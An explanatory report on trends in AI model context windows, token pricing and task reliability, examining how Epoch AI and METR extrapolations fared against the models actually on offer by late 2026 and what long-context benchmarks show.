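# Context length, inference cost and task reliability of AI models: what can be projected from 2026 to 2036

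## The three measures and how a trend is extrapolated

A large language model is a computer program that continues a given text one small piece at a time. Developers train these models on very large collections of text, and people use them to answer questions, write software, search documents and work through long jobs with little supervision. Three quantities describe much of what a user gets: how much text a model can take in at once, how much a result of a given quality costs, and how long a task the model can finish reliably. All three have improved roughly exponentially for several years, so people extrapolate the trends, sometimes as far as 2036. Judging whether these trends will continue requires knowing what each quantity measures.

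### Tokens, windows and prices

Models process text as tokens, which are short strings of characters, often a word or part of one. OpenAI's *How to count tokens with tiktoken* shows its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, dividing "tiktoken is great!" into six: "t", "ik", "token", " is", " great" and "!". As a rule of thumb, a token is about three-quarters of an English word, according to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*. This ratio can change with the tokenizer. Anthropic introduced a new one with Claude 4.7 that produces about 30% more tokens for the same text, according to Anthropic's *Pricing*. A million-token limit therefore holds about 23% less text, and an unchanged price per token means a price per page about 30% higher. Any long series of token counts or prices may contain similar breaks.

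The context window is the maximum number of tokens, as stated by the developer, that a model can handle in one request, including its own response. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares it to working memory and distinguishes it from the much larger body of text used to train the model. Anthropic's larger 2026 models have windows of one million tokens, enough to hold several novels.

Developers charge per million tokens and set separate prices for input (what the customer sends) and output (what the model writes). In autumn 2026 Anthropic charged $4 for input and $20 for output on Claude Opus 5.5. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, cost $10 and $50 on prompts of ordinary length, according to OpenAI's *Pricing*. Both companies halve their prices for batch work that can wait, and both charge far less for cached input, which is text their servers already processed in a recent request. The list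 price is the posted price before these discounts.

Many current models also produce reasoning tokens, working-out that the customer never sees, before the visible answer. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, these tokens take up room in the context window and are billed as output. In the company's sample request, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens were reasoning, so the customer paid for more than seven times as many tokens as the 162 in the answer. Hard problems can take tens of thousands of reasoning tokens. A setting lets the customer choose how much reasoning effort the model uses, so the cost and quality of an answer can vary even with the same model and list price.

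An AI agent is a model plus a scaffold, the ordinary software that lets the model act. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), a study from the evaluation organisation METR, mostly used a simple scaffold that let each model run programs on a computer and kept the accumulated text within the model's context window. The model proposes a command, the scaffold runs it and adds the result to the text, and the model rereads the whole text and proposes the next command. This continues until the model submits its work or gives up.

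### Quantities that are easy to confuse

A model may accept a request that fills its stated context window without making good use of it. Anthropic writes that accuracy and recall degrade as tokens accumulate, which it calls "context rot". Effective context length is the input length up to which a model still reaches a given accuracy on a given test, and it can be far shorter than the stated window. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI progress, estimated the length at which accuracy falls to 80% on two tests, one of following a story and one of finding the right passage in a long conversation. For Llama 4 Scout, which Meta released in April 2025 with a window of 10 million tokens, the estimate was about 464 tokens.

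The result also depends on the test. The best model of June 2025, a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored about 877,000 tokens on the same combined measure. That figure is partly an extrapolation, because one of the tests stopped at 192,000 tokens. It also comes from an easy setting of the passage-finding test, with a single distractor. With seven distractors, the same model stayed above 80% only on inputs of 8,000 tokens.

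This report uses three terms for price. The first, list price, was introduced above. The second, price at constant capability, is the lowest price at which a customer can buy a fixed level of test performance on a given date. It can fall while the list price of the newest model rises. OpenAI lists GPT-5 at $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, and Astra costs eight times as much for input and five times as much for output. Anthropic lists Claude Opus 4.1 at $15 and $75, and Opus 5.5 at $4 and $20. On any test where Opus 5.5 does at least as well as Opus 4.1, the price per token of that performance has dropped by 73% (about 65% per page, allowing for the new tokenizer). Someone could quote either the rise from GPT-5 to Astra or the fall from Opus 4.1 to Opus 5.5 as "the trend in AI prices".

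Cost per task is what the customer pays for all the tokens used to finish one task, including hidden reasoning and retries. OpenAI cautions that a lower price per million tokens does not necessarily lower the cost per task, since models differ in how many tokens they use. Anthropic gives the example of a one-hour coding session on Opus 5.5 with 50,000 input tokens and 15,000 output tokens. The input costs $0.20, the output $0.30 and running the session $0.08, for a total of $0.58. If 40,000 of the input tokens come from the cache, the total falls to about $0.43.

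That price is for one attempt, which may fail. If an attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, and the customer can recognise a failure and retry with the same odds, the average cost of a success is c/p. A 58-cent session that works half the time therefore costs an average of $1.16 per finished task, excluding the cost of checking the results.

The standard measure of task length is the time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an agent completes at a stated success rate. The agent itself may take ten minutes or a whole night to do a two-hour task. Kwa and colleagues put the 50% horizon of o3, an OpenAI model from April 2025, at about 110 minutes. Reliability is the share of attempts that succeed, and the horizon is much shorter when higher reliability is required. Across the models in the study, the 80% horizon was four to six times shorter than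 the 50% horizon, which for o3 would mean 18 to 28 minutes. The study had too few tasks to measure a 95% horizon with any confidence, but someone who wants to hand over work without checking it needs a success rate of at least 95%.

A 50% success rate is also ambiguous. It might mean that the agent has an even chance on every task of that length, or that it always completes the same half and fails the rest. Retrying helps only in the first case.

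### Fitting a straight line to a logarithm

The usual way to extrapolate any of these measures is simple. Take the models that set records, or came close, at their release. Plot the logarithm of the measure against the release date and fit a straight line:

log y = α + β·t

Here y is the measure, t the date in years, α the line's starting height and β its slope. On a logarithmic scale equal ratios take up equal distances, so the step from 8,000 tokens to 80,000 is as tall as the step from 1 million to 10 million, and a straight line means growth by the same factor every year. With natural logarithms that yearly factor is g = e^β. The doubling time T, in months, follows from it, and the conversion runs both ways:

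T = 12 × ln 2 / ln g

g = 2^(12/T)

A quantity that doubles every four months doubles three times a year, so it grows by a factor of 2^3 = 8. One that doubles every seven months grows about 3.3-fold a year. Epoch AI fitted a growth factor of 30 a year to context windows, which means they double about every two and a half months. For a falling price, the slope is negative and the same formulas give a halving time.

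The measured trend depends on which models and dates are chosen. Epoch AI counted a model as frontier if its context window was among the ten longest at its release. Suppose one instead took only the longest window at each of two dates and drew a line between them. A line from the first entry in Epoch's table, a Google model of May 2023 with 8,000 tokens, to Llama 4 Scout's 10 million gives a yearly growth factor of about 44. A line that starts eight weeks later, with Claude 2's 100,000 tokens, gives about 14. Fitting a line through many models reduces this problem but does not remove it, particularly when the data cover only two years.

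Over a decade, small disagreements about the rate become enormous. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval for its yearly factor of 10 to 50. Put as a doubling time this sounds fairly tight, roughly 2.1 to 3.6 months. But ten years of growth raises the factor to the tenth power:

10^10 = 10 billion

50^10 ≈ 10^17, or 100 million billion

The two ends differ by a factor of nearly 10 million. The error in the logarithm grows in proportion to the time ahead, so an uncertainty of 0.7 powers of ten per year becomes seven powers of ten over the decade. Even the low end, ten billion times Scout's window, is hard to take literally, because it equals 10^17 tokens, or about nine million words for every person alive.

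Extrapolating a better-measured trend is less uncertain, but the uncertainty is still large. Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% time horizon has doubled every 207 days since 2019, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. Over ten years, the two ends of that interval give time horizons that differ by a factor of about 110.

These intervals measure only how much the slope depends on the particular models and tasks in the sample. Researchers compute them by refitting the line to many random resamples of the same data. Because every refitted line is straight, the intervals leave out the chance that growth speeds up, slows down or stops, which may well be the larger part of the uncertainty over ten years. Estimating how often exponential trends last that long requires historical data from other technologies.

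### How the measures affect one another

Carrying the three lines forward separately assumes that they are independent, which they are not.

Inference cost depends on context length because, as Anthropic describes, each turn of a conversation or an agent's run normally sends the model the entire history so far. If every turn adds *a* tokens, the history grows in proportion to the number of turns *n*, but the total input over the run is *a* × *n*(*n* + 1)/2, which grows with the square of *n*. An agent that adds 2,000 tokens per turn has sent about 10 million input tokens after 100 turns and about 40 million after 200. At Opus 5.5's list price for input, that comes to roughly $40 and $160, excluding output.

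Caching makes these runs much cheaper. If each turn follows quickly enough that the earlier history is still in the cache, the two runs cost about $3 and $10, though doubling the length still more than triples the bill. Developers can also have the system replace old history with a summary, a technique called compaction. This keeps the input from growing without end, but the summary may leave out something the agent later needs.

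Long inputs can also cost more per token. OpenAI charges $20 for input and $75 for output on long requests to Astra, compared with $10 and $50 on shorter ones. Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 5.5 costs five times as much per token once the prompt passes 100,000 tokens, so doubling the input from 100,000 to 200,000 tokens multiplies its price by ten. These surcharges change over time. In October 2025 Anthropic doubled the input price of Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 above 200,000 tokens, but a year later most of its new models had one rate for the whole million-token window.

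Money can also buy reliability, through repeated attempts. If every attempt has an independent chance p of success, then the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, tried this on real software bugs that come with automatic tests. The model was DeepSeek-Coder-V2, an open-weight model, which means that its developer has published its parameters and anyone can run it. They estimated success from the attempts themselves. If c out of N attempts at a problem are correct, and C(n, k) stands for the number of ways to pick k items out of n, then

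pass@k = the average over all problems of 1 − C(N − c, k) / C(N, k)

The fraction is the probability that k attempts picked at random from the N all fail. One attempt solved 15.9% of the bugs, five solved about 30%, and 250 solved 56%. By the simple formula, five attempts would have solved 58% if every bug had had the same 15.9% chance of being solved on each attempt. Most of the failures came from particular bugs that the model could hardly ever fix, and only some from bad luck.

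Still, the extra attempts could be worth paying for. Five attempts per bug with the cheap DeepSeek model cost $10.80 for the whole set. One attempt per bug with OpenAI's GPT-4o cost $39 and solved 24% of the set, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $51 and solved 26.7%. These models date from 2024 and the prices are long out of date, but buying reliability with cheap tokens works the same way now.

Making many attempts helps only where something can pick out the correct one, such as a set of tests for software or a proof checker for formal mathematics. Brown and colleagues also gave a small Llama model mathematics problems in ordinary words, without such a checker. Going from 100 attempts to 10,000 raised the share of problems with at least one correct answer from 82.9% to 98.4%. But the share for which the best automatic selection method chose a correct answer rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%, so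 the method missed most of what the extra attempts had added.

A model's success rate, and therefore its time horizon, depends partly on how much the tester was willing to spend. Cost also depends on task length, because longer tasks use more tokens, which offsets the savings from lower token prices. If token prices fall tenfold and input grows with the square of a task's length, the same budget pays for a task only about three times as long.

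## Context windows as developers have announced them

In 2018, OpenAI's first GPT model could take in 512 tokens, or roughly 380 words. By the end of 2026, the company's flagship model could take in about a million tokens, some 2,000 times as many. The growth was uneven. The first six doublings, up to GPT-4's 32,768 tokens, took about five years. The next five took less than a year, ending in February 2024, when Google announced a one-million-token window for Gemini 1.5. Nearly three years later, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all still offer about a million.

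The table lists announced context windows that set a record or were much longer than most models offered. The figures up to 2022 come from the blogger Matt Rickard's *The Context Length Observation*, and those for 2023 come from Epoch AI's table of models and a chronology by the podcast Latent Space. The later figures come mostly from the companies' own claims.

| Date | Model | Stated window (tokens) | Terms of access |
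|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | GPT-1 (OpenAI) | 512 | |
| 2019 | GPT-2 (OpenAI) | 1,024 | |
| 2020 | GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 2,048 | |
| 2022 | GPT-3.5 (OpenAI) | 4,096 | |
| June 2023 | GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 32,768 | |
| July 2023 | Claude 2 (Anthropic) | 100,000 | |
| 6 November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo (OpenAI) | 128,000 | |
| 21 November 2023 | Claude 2.1 (Anthropic) | 200,000 | |
| February 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro (Google) | 1 million | Limited preview |
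| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro (Google) | 2 million | Private preview |
| August 2024 | LTM-2-mini (Magic) | 100 million | Company reported training it |
| April 2025 | Llama 4 Scout (Meta) | 10 million | Open-weight |
| May 2026 | SubQ (Subquadratic) | 12 million | Research result |
| July 2026 | Protea (Refiant AI) | 10 million | Free on the company's platform |
| October 2026 | Fern 0.1 (Mirendil) | 10 million | Early access on application |
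| December 2026 | Savant (Subquadratic) | 4 million | On sale |

A single model can have several context windows at once, so anyone drawing a trend line in mid-2024 could have used any of four figures for Gemini 1.5. When Google announced the model, the programmer Simon Willison (2024) noted that it would handle 128,000 tokens in general release, one million in a limited preview and ten million in research tests. In *What is a long context window?*, on Google's blog, Gartenberg (2024) called the one-million-token window the longest of any large foundation model to date. Three months later, Google (2024) opened a private preview of two million tokens and spoke of "the ultimate goal of infinite context".

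### Epoch AI's fit, and what happened next

Epoch AI estimated that context windows grew by a factor of 30 a year (90% interval: 10 to 50) during this period. It started with 123 models released between May 2023 and June 2025 and fitted the trend to those whose context windows were among the ten longest at release. The R² of the fit is 0.76, so release date accounts for about three-quarters of the variation among those models.

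The rule for keeping models probably makes this line too steep. In the first few months the data contain fewer than ten models, so all of them qualify as frontier models, including Llama 2, which had a 4,000-token window and came out a week after Claude 2 arrived with 100,000. By February 2025 ten models in the data had windows of a million tokens or more, so later million-token models such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro do not qualify. Only Llama 4 Scout qualifies after 5 February 2025. The fit can hardly show a plateau, because the sample excludes new models that only match the leaders.

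The longest context window in Epoch AI's table had already plateaued. It reached two million tokens in May 2024, and only Scout exceeded that over the following thirteen months.

December 2026 is 20 months after Scout's release, long enough for a test. Starting from Scout's ten million tokens, the central estimate gives

10 million × 30^(20/12) ≈ 2.9 billion tokens

and the low end of the interval gives

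10 million × 10^(20/12) ≈ 460 million tokens.

Scout may be an unfair starting point because it was far ahead of everything else. A projection from the one million tokens that Google and OpenAI offered in June 2025 gives about 32 million by December 2026 at the low end and about 160 million at the central estimate.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the flagship model's context window as 1,050,000 tokens, of which at most 922,000 can be input. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists one million for all four of its latest models, from Fable 5.2, which it recommends for the most demanding work, to the small Haiku 5.5. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon takes 1,048,576, according to AI Toolbox (2026), a website that tracks Gemini's limits. Among Chinese developers, Alibaba reached one million in November 2024 with Qwen Turbo, according to Epoch AI's table. Its Qwen 3.6 Plus had the same window in early 2026, according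 to AI Central's *The million token models*. DeepSeek was well behind when Epoch AI's data ended, with about 130,000 tokens for the May 2025 version of R1.

The leading laboratories' context windows are about 440 times shorter than the low end of the interval measured from Scout, and about 30 times shorter than the low end measured from June 2025. The interval allowed for faster or slower growth, but these companies' context windows stopped growing.

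An earlier rule of thumb failed in the opposite direction. Late in 2023 Rickard observed that the context windows of OpenAI's models had doubled about once a year for five years, and he offered this as a counterpart to Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. He formally stated his own rule as a doubling every two years too, which doesn't fit his series. Even the yearly rate depended on where the series ended. The window doubled four times between GPT-1 and the original GPT-4, which had 8,192 tokens, and eight times between GPT-1 and GPT-4 Turbo, which was released the same year as GPT-4.

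Rickard's rule of yearly doubling, starting from GPT-4 Turbo's 128,000 tokens, gives about 180,000 for May 2024, when Google was previewing two million. The rule was too low by a factor of eleven only six months after its starting point. Extended to December 2026, it gives about 1.1 million tokens, almost exactly what the leading laboratories offer. This match is mostly luck, since windows grew far beyond the rule's projection and then stopped growing until the projection caught up. Even so, a forecast made with this slow rule in 2023 would have been much closer to the windows of 2026 than one made with the fitted rule in 2025.

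### Windows longer than a million tokens

By December 2026, a customer who wanted a much longer context window could buy access to a four-million-token window from Subquadratic, try a ten-million-token window at Refiant AI, or run Llama 4 Scout on rented machines. The other large figures come from research results and models with restricted access.

The startup Magic has made the largest claim. Its *100M Token Context Windows* reports that the company had trained LTM-2-mini, a model with room for about 750 novels or ten million lines of code. Part of the evidence was HashHop, a test in which a model has to follow a chain of random character strings through its input. Magic called such tests "toy tasks". They may be useful for comparing designs, but they are weak evidence that a model could work with 750 novels. Willison quoted the announcement in August 2024. Almost two years later Viroshan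 Naicker, the chief executive of Refiant AI, said that long-context AI "hasn't really been commercially available", though he had an interest in saying so because he was launching a competing product.

That product, Protea, comes in versions with context windows of one, five and ten million tokens, free and without a waiting list, according to TechCabal's *Refiant AI launches 10 million-token large language model* (2026). Its largest announced window matches Scout's. The startup also said it had an internal prototype with a window of 100 million tokens and was exploring how to benchmark it.

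Sources differ on whether Subquadratic's 12-million-token context window was part of a product release or only a research result. The figure appears in the title of SiliconANGLE's *Subquadratic launches with $29M to bring 12M-token context windows to AI* (2026). SoylentNews, reposting an article from The New Stack, reported that the company was launching a beta version with the full 12 million tokens and planned a model with 50 million. However, *Introducing SubQ*, by co-founder Justin Dangel (2026), calls the model SubQ 1M-Preview and describes the 12 million as a "research result". The company's products were in private beta. LLM Reference's *SubQ 1M-Preview on SubQ API* lists a production window of one million tokens and says that the architecture was tested to 12 million.

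Seven months later, Subquadratic released Savant with a window of four million tokens. It charges $0.10 per million input tokens, so filling the window once costs 40 cents. In *Subquadratic releases Savant AI model to bring low-cost, ultra-long-context reasoning to agents*, Dotson (2026) asked the chief executive, Alex Whedon, why the window was only four million tokens. Whedon answered that he wanted customers to get used to a very large window first, and that the company would collect feedback before expanding it. That may be true, but a company whose model did not yet work well enough at 12 million tokens might give the same answer.

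Mirendil's Fern 0.1 was further from the market. In late October 2026 developers could only apply for early access, and Mirendil had yet to publish full results on long inputs. *Mirendil 推出首款大模型 Fern 0.1，支持千万级上下文专注智能体开发*, a Chinese news report by 杨 (2026), gives the model's window as ten million tokens, which Mirendil equates to almost 500,000 lines of code. At Magic's ratio of ten tokens per line, it would be a million lines. Mirendil announced in November that it had raised $1 billion, but AiSeek's *Mirendil Raises $1B in Series A to Expand Access to Frontier AI* (2026) still mentions only a product in private beta.

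Unlike the other models, Scout is open-weight, and the obstacle to running it is hardware. *Why 10 Million Token Context Windows Aren't Available Yet* (2025), a post by the coding-tool company Roo Code, estimates that serving a single request of ten million tokens takes a dedicated cluster of 16 to 32 graphics processors.

### Why a specification can jump, stall or shrink

The context window a developer announces is a commercial decision, up to the maximum that the model and servers can handle. On 14 April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 with a window of one million tokens, and two days later it released o3, a stronger reasoning model, with 200,000. The limit can also depend on how a customer accesses the model. In July 2026 TechCabal reported a limit of 500,000 tokens for Claude on certain enterprise plans, when Anthropic was already selling a one-million-token window to developers.

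Context windows can grow in jumps because developers can lengthen them without training a new model from scratch. Training on long inputs from the start is expensive, and long documents are scarce. Rickard points out that most documents in Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages, have fewer than 2,000 tokens. Developers more commonly take a finished model and train it a little further on longer inputs. Meta did this when it built Code Llama from Llama 2, extending the window from 4,000 tokens to 16,000. After a fourfold increase like this, the window may not change for years.

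Anthropic's longest context window stayed at 200,000 tokens from November 2023 until August 2025, when the company offered Claude Sonnet 4 with a window of a million. At first only customers who had bought at least $400 of credit could use the longer window, as Willison noted. In March 2026 the company opened the full window to all customers of two newer models and dropped its surcharge on long prompts, according to Anthropic's *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6*. A chart of the longest window would show the single increase to a million tokens, but not the spread of that window from a restricted trial to the company's whole current range. That spread probably mattered more to customers than a move from one million to two would have.

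Google's experimental Gemini 2.0 Pro, released in February 2025, accepted two million tokens. Gemini 2.5 Pro, released seven weeks later, accepted only 1,048,576, according to Google's *Gemini models*, and Google kept that limit for Gemini 3 Pro. Yet Epoch AI estimates that effective context length rose from about 2,000 tokens for Gemini 2.0 Pro to at least 13,000 for every version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in the data.

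The stall at one million tokens has at least two plausible causes. One is that long inputs are expensive to process. In the standard design a model compares every token with every other, so doubling the input quadruples the number of comparisons, and memory use grows as well. Some developers pass part of the cost on to customers. In March 2026 Willison observed that Google charged more for prompts above 200,000 tokens and OpenAI for those above 272,000, and OpenAI has kept the same threshold for Astra. Long prompts are also slow. AI Central puts the wait before the first word of an answer at more than two minutes when the window is full.

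The other cause is weak demand. Whedon told Dotson that the businesses Subquadratic has worked with typically send 100,000 to 200,000 tokens, even to models that accept a million. He wants them to send more, and his evidence covers only his own company's contacts. But if those businesses are typical, most customers would gain little from a window of ten million. They may send less because models become less accurate on long inputs. If so, better accuracy could increase demand.

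### Summaries as a substitute for longer windows

Demand for longer windows also depends on compaction, the summarising of an agent's earlier history. An agent's window would otherwise have to grow with the length of its work, but compaction lets the agent continue indefinitely in a window of fixed size, as long as the summaries keep what it needs.

Compaction also saves money, because the agent resends less history at each turn. An agent that adds 2,000 tokens per turn fills a million-token window after 500 turns, by which time it has sent about 250 million input tokens. If the system instead replaces the history with a 20,000-token summary each time it reaches 200,000 tokens, the same 500 turns take about 52 million input tokens, roughly a fifth as many, plus the tokens used to write five summaries. Caching narrows the difference in cost, but with compaction the agent never needs more than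 a fifth of the window, even over 5,000 turns.

Compaction, which replaces earlier context with a summary, loses detail. In the German version of its March 2026 announcement, *Kontextfenster mit 1 Mio. Tokens ist jetzt für Opus 4.6*, Anthropic presents the million-token window as a way to avoid lossy summaries. It quotes a customer whose coding agent used more than 100,000 tokens searching through logs and source code before compaction began: "Details vanish. You're debugging in circles." Subquadratic likewise argues that with four million tokens, an agent can keep its full history and go back to the original information.

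Retrieval is another substitute. A search program picks out the passages that seem relevant, and only those go into the window. Whedon objects to it for much the same reason that the customer complained about compaction. Whoever filters the data has to guess which questions will come up, and a later question may need something that was left out.

The length of context windows in 2036 therefore depends partly on how well summaries and retrieval can substitute for longer ones. If these methods lose little important information, agents could work for weeks within a million-token window, and developers would have little reason to offer much more. If the losses remain serious and long inputs get cheaper, the leading laboratories could move to ten million tokens in a single release, as they did with one million.

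## Controlled tests of how well models use long inputs

Customers have little reason to fill a long context window if doing so makes the answers worse. Researchers test for this by asking a model a question whose answer they already know and varying the amount of text they supply with it. How far accuracy falls as the text gets longer depends heavily on the kind of question.

### The tests, from easy to hard

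In the best-known design, the needle in a haystack, a tester plants one sentence (the needle) in a long document about other things and asks about it. In late 2023 Greg Kamradt planted a sentence saying that the best thing to do in San Francisco was to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park, then asked GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 2.1 for the best thing to do in the city. *Context rot* (Lee, 2025) reports that both models did worse as the document grew, especially when the sentence was in the middle. Claude 3 did much better in March 2024, and newer models score so close to perfect that the test hardly separates them. *Evaluating Long Context (Reasoning) Ability* (nrehiew) describes a later suite, RULER, which added more needles, some of them misleading.

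Kamradt's question repeats words from the needle, so a model can succeed by matching strings. NoLiMa, a test that Adobe researchers published in February 2025, removes the shared words. For example, the needle might be "Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House" and the question "Which character has been to Dresden?" To answer, the model has to use the fact that the opera house is in Dresden. Lee reports that GPT-4o got 99% right in short prompts and 70% at 32,000 tokens. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 88% to 30%, and Llama 4 Scout from 82% to 22%, although 32,000 tokens is only 0.3% of Llama 4 Scout's stated window. Accuracy dropped further when the question was about Saxony, because the model then also had to use the fact that Dresden is in Saxony.

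Multi-round co-reference resolution (MRCR) tests whether a model can tell near-identical passages apart. The input is a long conversation in which the user repeats a request, such as for a poem about one topic, and gets a different response each time. The model then has to reproduce a specific response, such as the fourth poem. The easiest version has two such passages and the hardest has eight. The score measures how closely the model's text matches the right passage, averaged over all problems.

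Fiction.liveBench tests models with questions about a story. This is closer to ordinary reading because an answer can depend on several events, not just one passage.

OpenAI's GraphWalks requires reasoning across the whole input. It fills the context window with a network of links between meaningless codes. In the first task, the model lists every code that links to a given code. In the second, it lists every code exactly *N* steps from a starting code, so an early mistake causes errors in later steps. The score penalises both missing and wrong codes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports scores of 95.1 on the first task and 61.5 on the second at about 256,000 tokens, and 71.1 and 41.2 at about a million. Anthropic rewrote an ambiguous instruction and corrected a scoring formula that gave no points for a correct empty list, so these scores are not strictly comparable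 with those from the public version.

### Epoch AI's 80%-accuracy length

Epoch AI's estimates of effective context length combine Fiction.liveBench with the two-passage version of MRCR. For each test Epoch AI fitted a straight line to accuracy against the logarithm of the input length L:

accuracy = a − b × log₁₀ L

The line crosses 80% at

L80 = 10^((a − 0.8)/b)

Epoch AI then averaged the lengths from the two tests. The straight lines fit fairly well, with an average R² of 0.79, but only 30 of the 56 models with any results had results on both tests. For the other 26, Epoch AI predicted the missing length from the length on the other test, although the relation between the two tests has an R² of only 0.37.

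Under this formula, a large increase in L80 can reflect only a small gain in accuracy, especially for models whose accuracy falls slowly with length. Suppose a model loses ten percentage points of accuracy with every tenfold increase in length. If its successor is five points better at every length, L80 becomes about three times longer. If both models lose only five points per tenfold increase, the same improvement makes L80 ten times longer.

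This partly explains the large gap between Llama 4 Scout and the June 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Window size was a poor predictor of L80 for other models too. OpenAI's o3 had an L80 of about 126,000 tokens, while GPT-4.1 had an L80 of about 2,400 tokens despite a window five times as large.

The estimates also vary widely between versions of one model. Gemini 2.5 Pro appears four times in ten weeks, with an L80 of about 122,500 tokens in March 2025, 13,600 in April, 25,700 in May and 877,000 in June. Some of this variation is probably noise, because the March and April estimates differ ninefold even though the names of both entries contain the same date and may well refer to the same model.

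Reasoning also affects L80. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4 and one version of Gemini 2.5 Flash each appear twice, once with a suffix that seems to mark a budget of 8,000 reasoning tokens. L80 is four to eight times longer with the suffix than without it. A customer who pays for more reasoning may get a longer effective context from the same model.

For the leading models, Epoch AI's fit gives growth by a factor of 3,000 a year (90% interval 200 to 20,000), or a doubling roughly every month. The R² is 0.59, and the data cover less than nine months. The top-ten rule again included every early entry, even Qwen Turbo with an L80 of 57 tokens.

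The growth rate calculated between record-holders depends heavily on a single model. From Gemini 1.5 Pro in September 2024 (about 6,900 tokens) to Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025, the growth factor is roughly 1,000 a year. If the endpoint is instead the previous record of about 142,000 tokens, set 16 days earlier, the factor is roughly 100 a year.

The fitted trend has already failed. From June 2025 to December 2026, even the low end of the interval gives

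877,000 × 200^1.5 ≈ 2.5 billion tokens.

No model can use more text than it accepts, and the leading laboratories' models accept about a million tokens.

### Changing only the length

A longer GraphWalks problem also has a larger network to search, so a lower score may reflect a harder problem as well as a longer input. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) describes experiments that separate difficulty from length. Chroma works on retrieval for AI applications, so it benefits if long inputs look unreliable, but it published the code for others to check.

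Chroma tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3. In the main experiments, it kept the question and the needle (the text containing the answer) fixed and varied the amount of surrounding text, called the haystack. The haystacks were essays by the investor Paul Graham or research papers, and Chroma checked beforehand that they did not contain an answer. It tested each combination of needle and haystack at eight input lengths, with the needle in eleven positions. This took almost 200,000 model calls across all combinations.

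One item shows how a distractor works. The table paraphrases everything except the question.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Question | "What was the best writing advice I got from my college classmate?" |
| Needle | The college classmate's best tip was to write every week. |
| Distractor 1 | A college professor's best tip was to write every day. |
| Distractor 2 | The college classmate's worst advice was to write each essay in five styles. |
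| Distractor 3 | A high-school classmate's best advice was to write each essay in three styles. |
| Distractor 4 | The writer once thought the college classmate's best advice was to write each essay in four styles, but no longer does. |

Accuracy fell as the input grew, and it fell faster when the needle was less similar in meaning to the question. The better models handled the same loosely matched pairs well in short inputs, so the pairs themselves were not too hard. One distractor lowered accuracy and four lowered it further, and the effect was larger in longer inputs. Claude models tended to reply that they could not find an answer, while GPT models more often gave a confident wrong one. The needle's position made no notable difference, unlike in Kamradt's early tests.

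The models also did better when Chroma shuffled the haystack's sentences into random order than when it left the essays intact. Chroma does not know why. If the effect holds more widely, tests that use shuffled filler overstate how well models handle real documents.

Another experiment used 306 questions about a user's chat history. In one condition the model received the whole history, about 113,000 tokens on average, and in the other only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. Every model did better with the short version. Reasoning improved scores in both conditions but did not close the gap. In one case Claude Sonnet 4, without reasoning, replied that the history lacked the dates of a gardening workshop and a tomato planting, although it contained both.

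Models' accuracy fell with length even when they only had to copy text. Chroma asked models to reproduce a single word repeated up to 10,000 times, with one different word somewhere in the sequence. Gemini 2.5 Pro began to produce unrelated text in sequences of 500 to 750 words. Because the output grows with the input, this test does not isolate the effect of a long input.

### MRCR scores at a million tokens

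These experiments show that length alone could lower accuracy in the models of mid-2025. Seven months later, Opus 4.6 did far better than its rivals on the hardest version of MRCR, which has eight near-identical passages. The table gives scores out of 100 for two ranges of input length. The figures for Opus 4.7 come from All Things How, a technology site that compared the model's system card with its predecessor's. The rest come from the Opus 4.6 system card, whose scores for Google's and OpenAI's models come from Context Arena, an outside testing site.

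| Model | 128,000–256,000 tokens | 524,000–1,024,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.8 | 18.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 45.4 | 24.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 58.5 | 32.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.9 | Not given |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.9 | 78.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.2 | 32.2 |

Differences of a few points between these scores mean little. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 brings one million token context window* reported 76% for Opus 4.6 at a million tokens, which is Anthropic's score at the maximum effort setting. The 78.3 comes from a run with a budget of 64,000 reasoning tokens. OpenAI's score for GPT-5.2 in the shorter range was 70.0, six points above Context Arena's. Sonnet 4.5 scored higher in the longer range than in the shorter one.

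Some problems in the longer range exceed the million-token limit for customers, so Anthropic ran them with an internal setting. On the problems that fit within the limit, Opus 4.6 scored within one point of its result on the full set.

The drop from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7 is much too large to dismiss in this way. Opus 4.7 was better at programming, scoring 87.6% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, compared with 80.8% for Opus 4.6. But it scored 33 points lower on MRCR in the shorter range and 46 points lower in the longer one. devtake's *Claude Opus 4.7 is here, and the long-context benchmarks got worse* and AI Central both call MRCR Anthropic's own test, but the version in use is OpenAI's.

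The cause is unclear. Anthropic's new tokenizer could be part of it, since it made each problem about 30% longer for Opus 4.7. It cannot be the main cause, because Opus 4.6 still scored 78.3 on inputs about four times as long as those on which Opus 4.7 scored 59.2. Another possible cause is a change in how much the model reasons before it answers, since reasoning strongly affected Epoch AI's estimates. The training that improved the model's programming may also have weakened its retrieval.

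When it announced Opus 4.7, Anthropic wrote that the model makes better use of notes saved in files, so new tasks need less context at the start. Anthropic did not say this explained the MRCR score, but a developer that expects its customers' agents to keep notes in files has less reason to train for recall across a full window.

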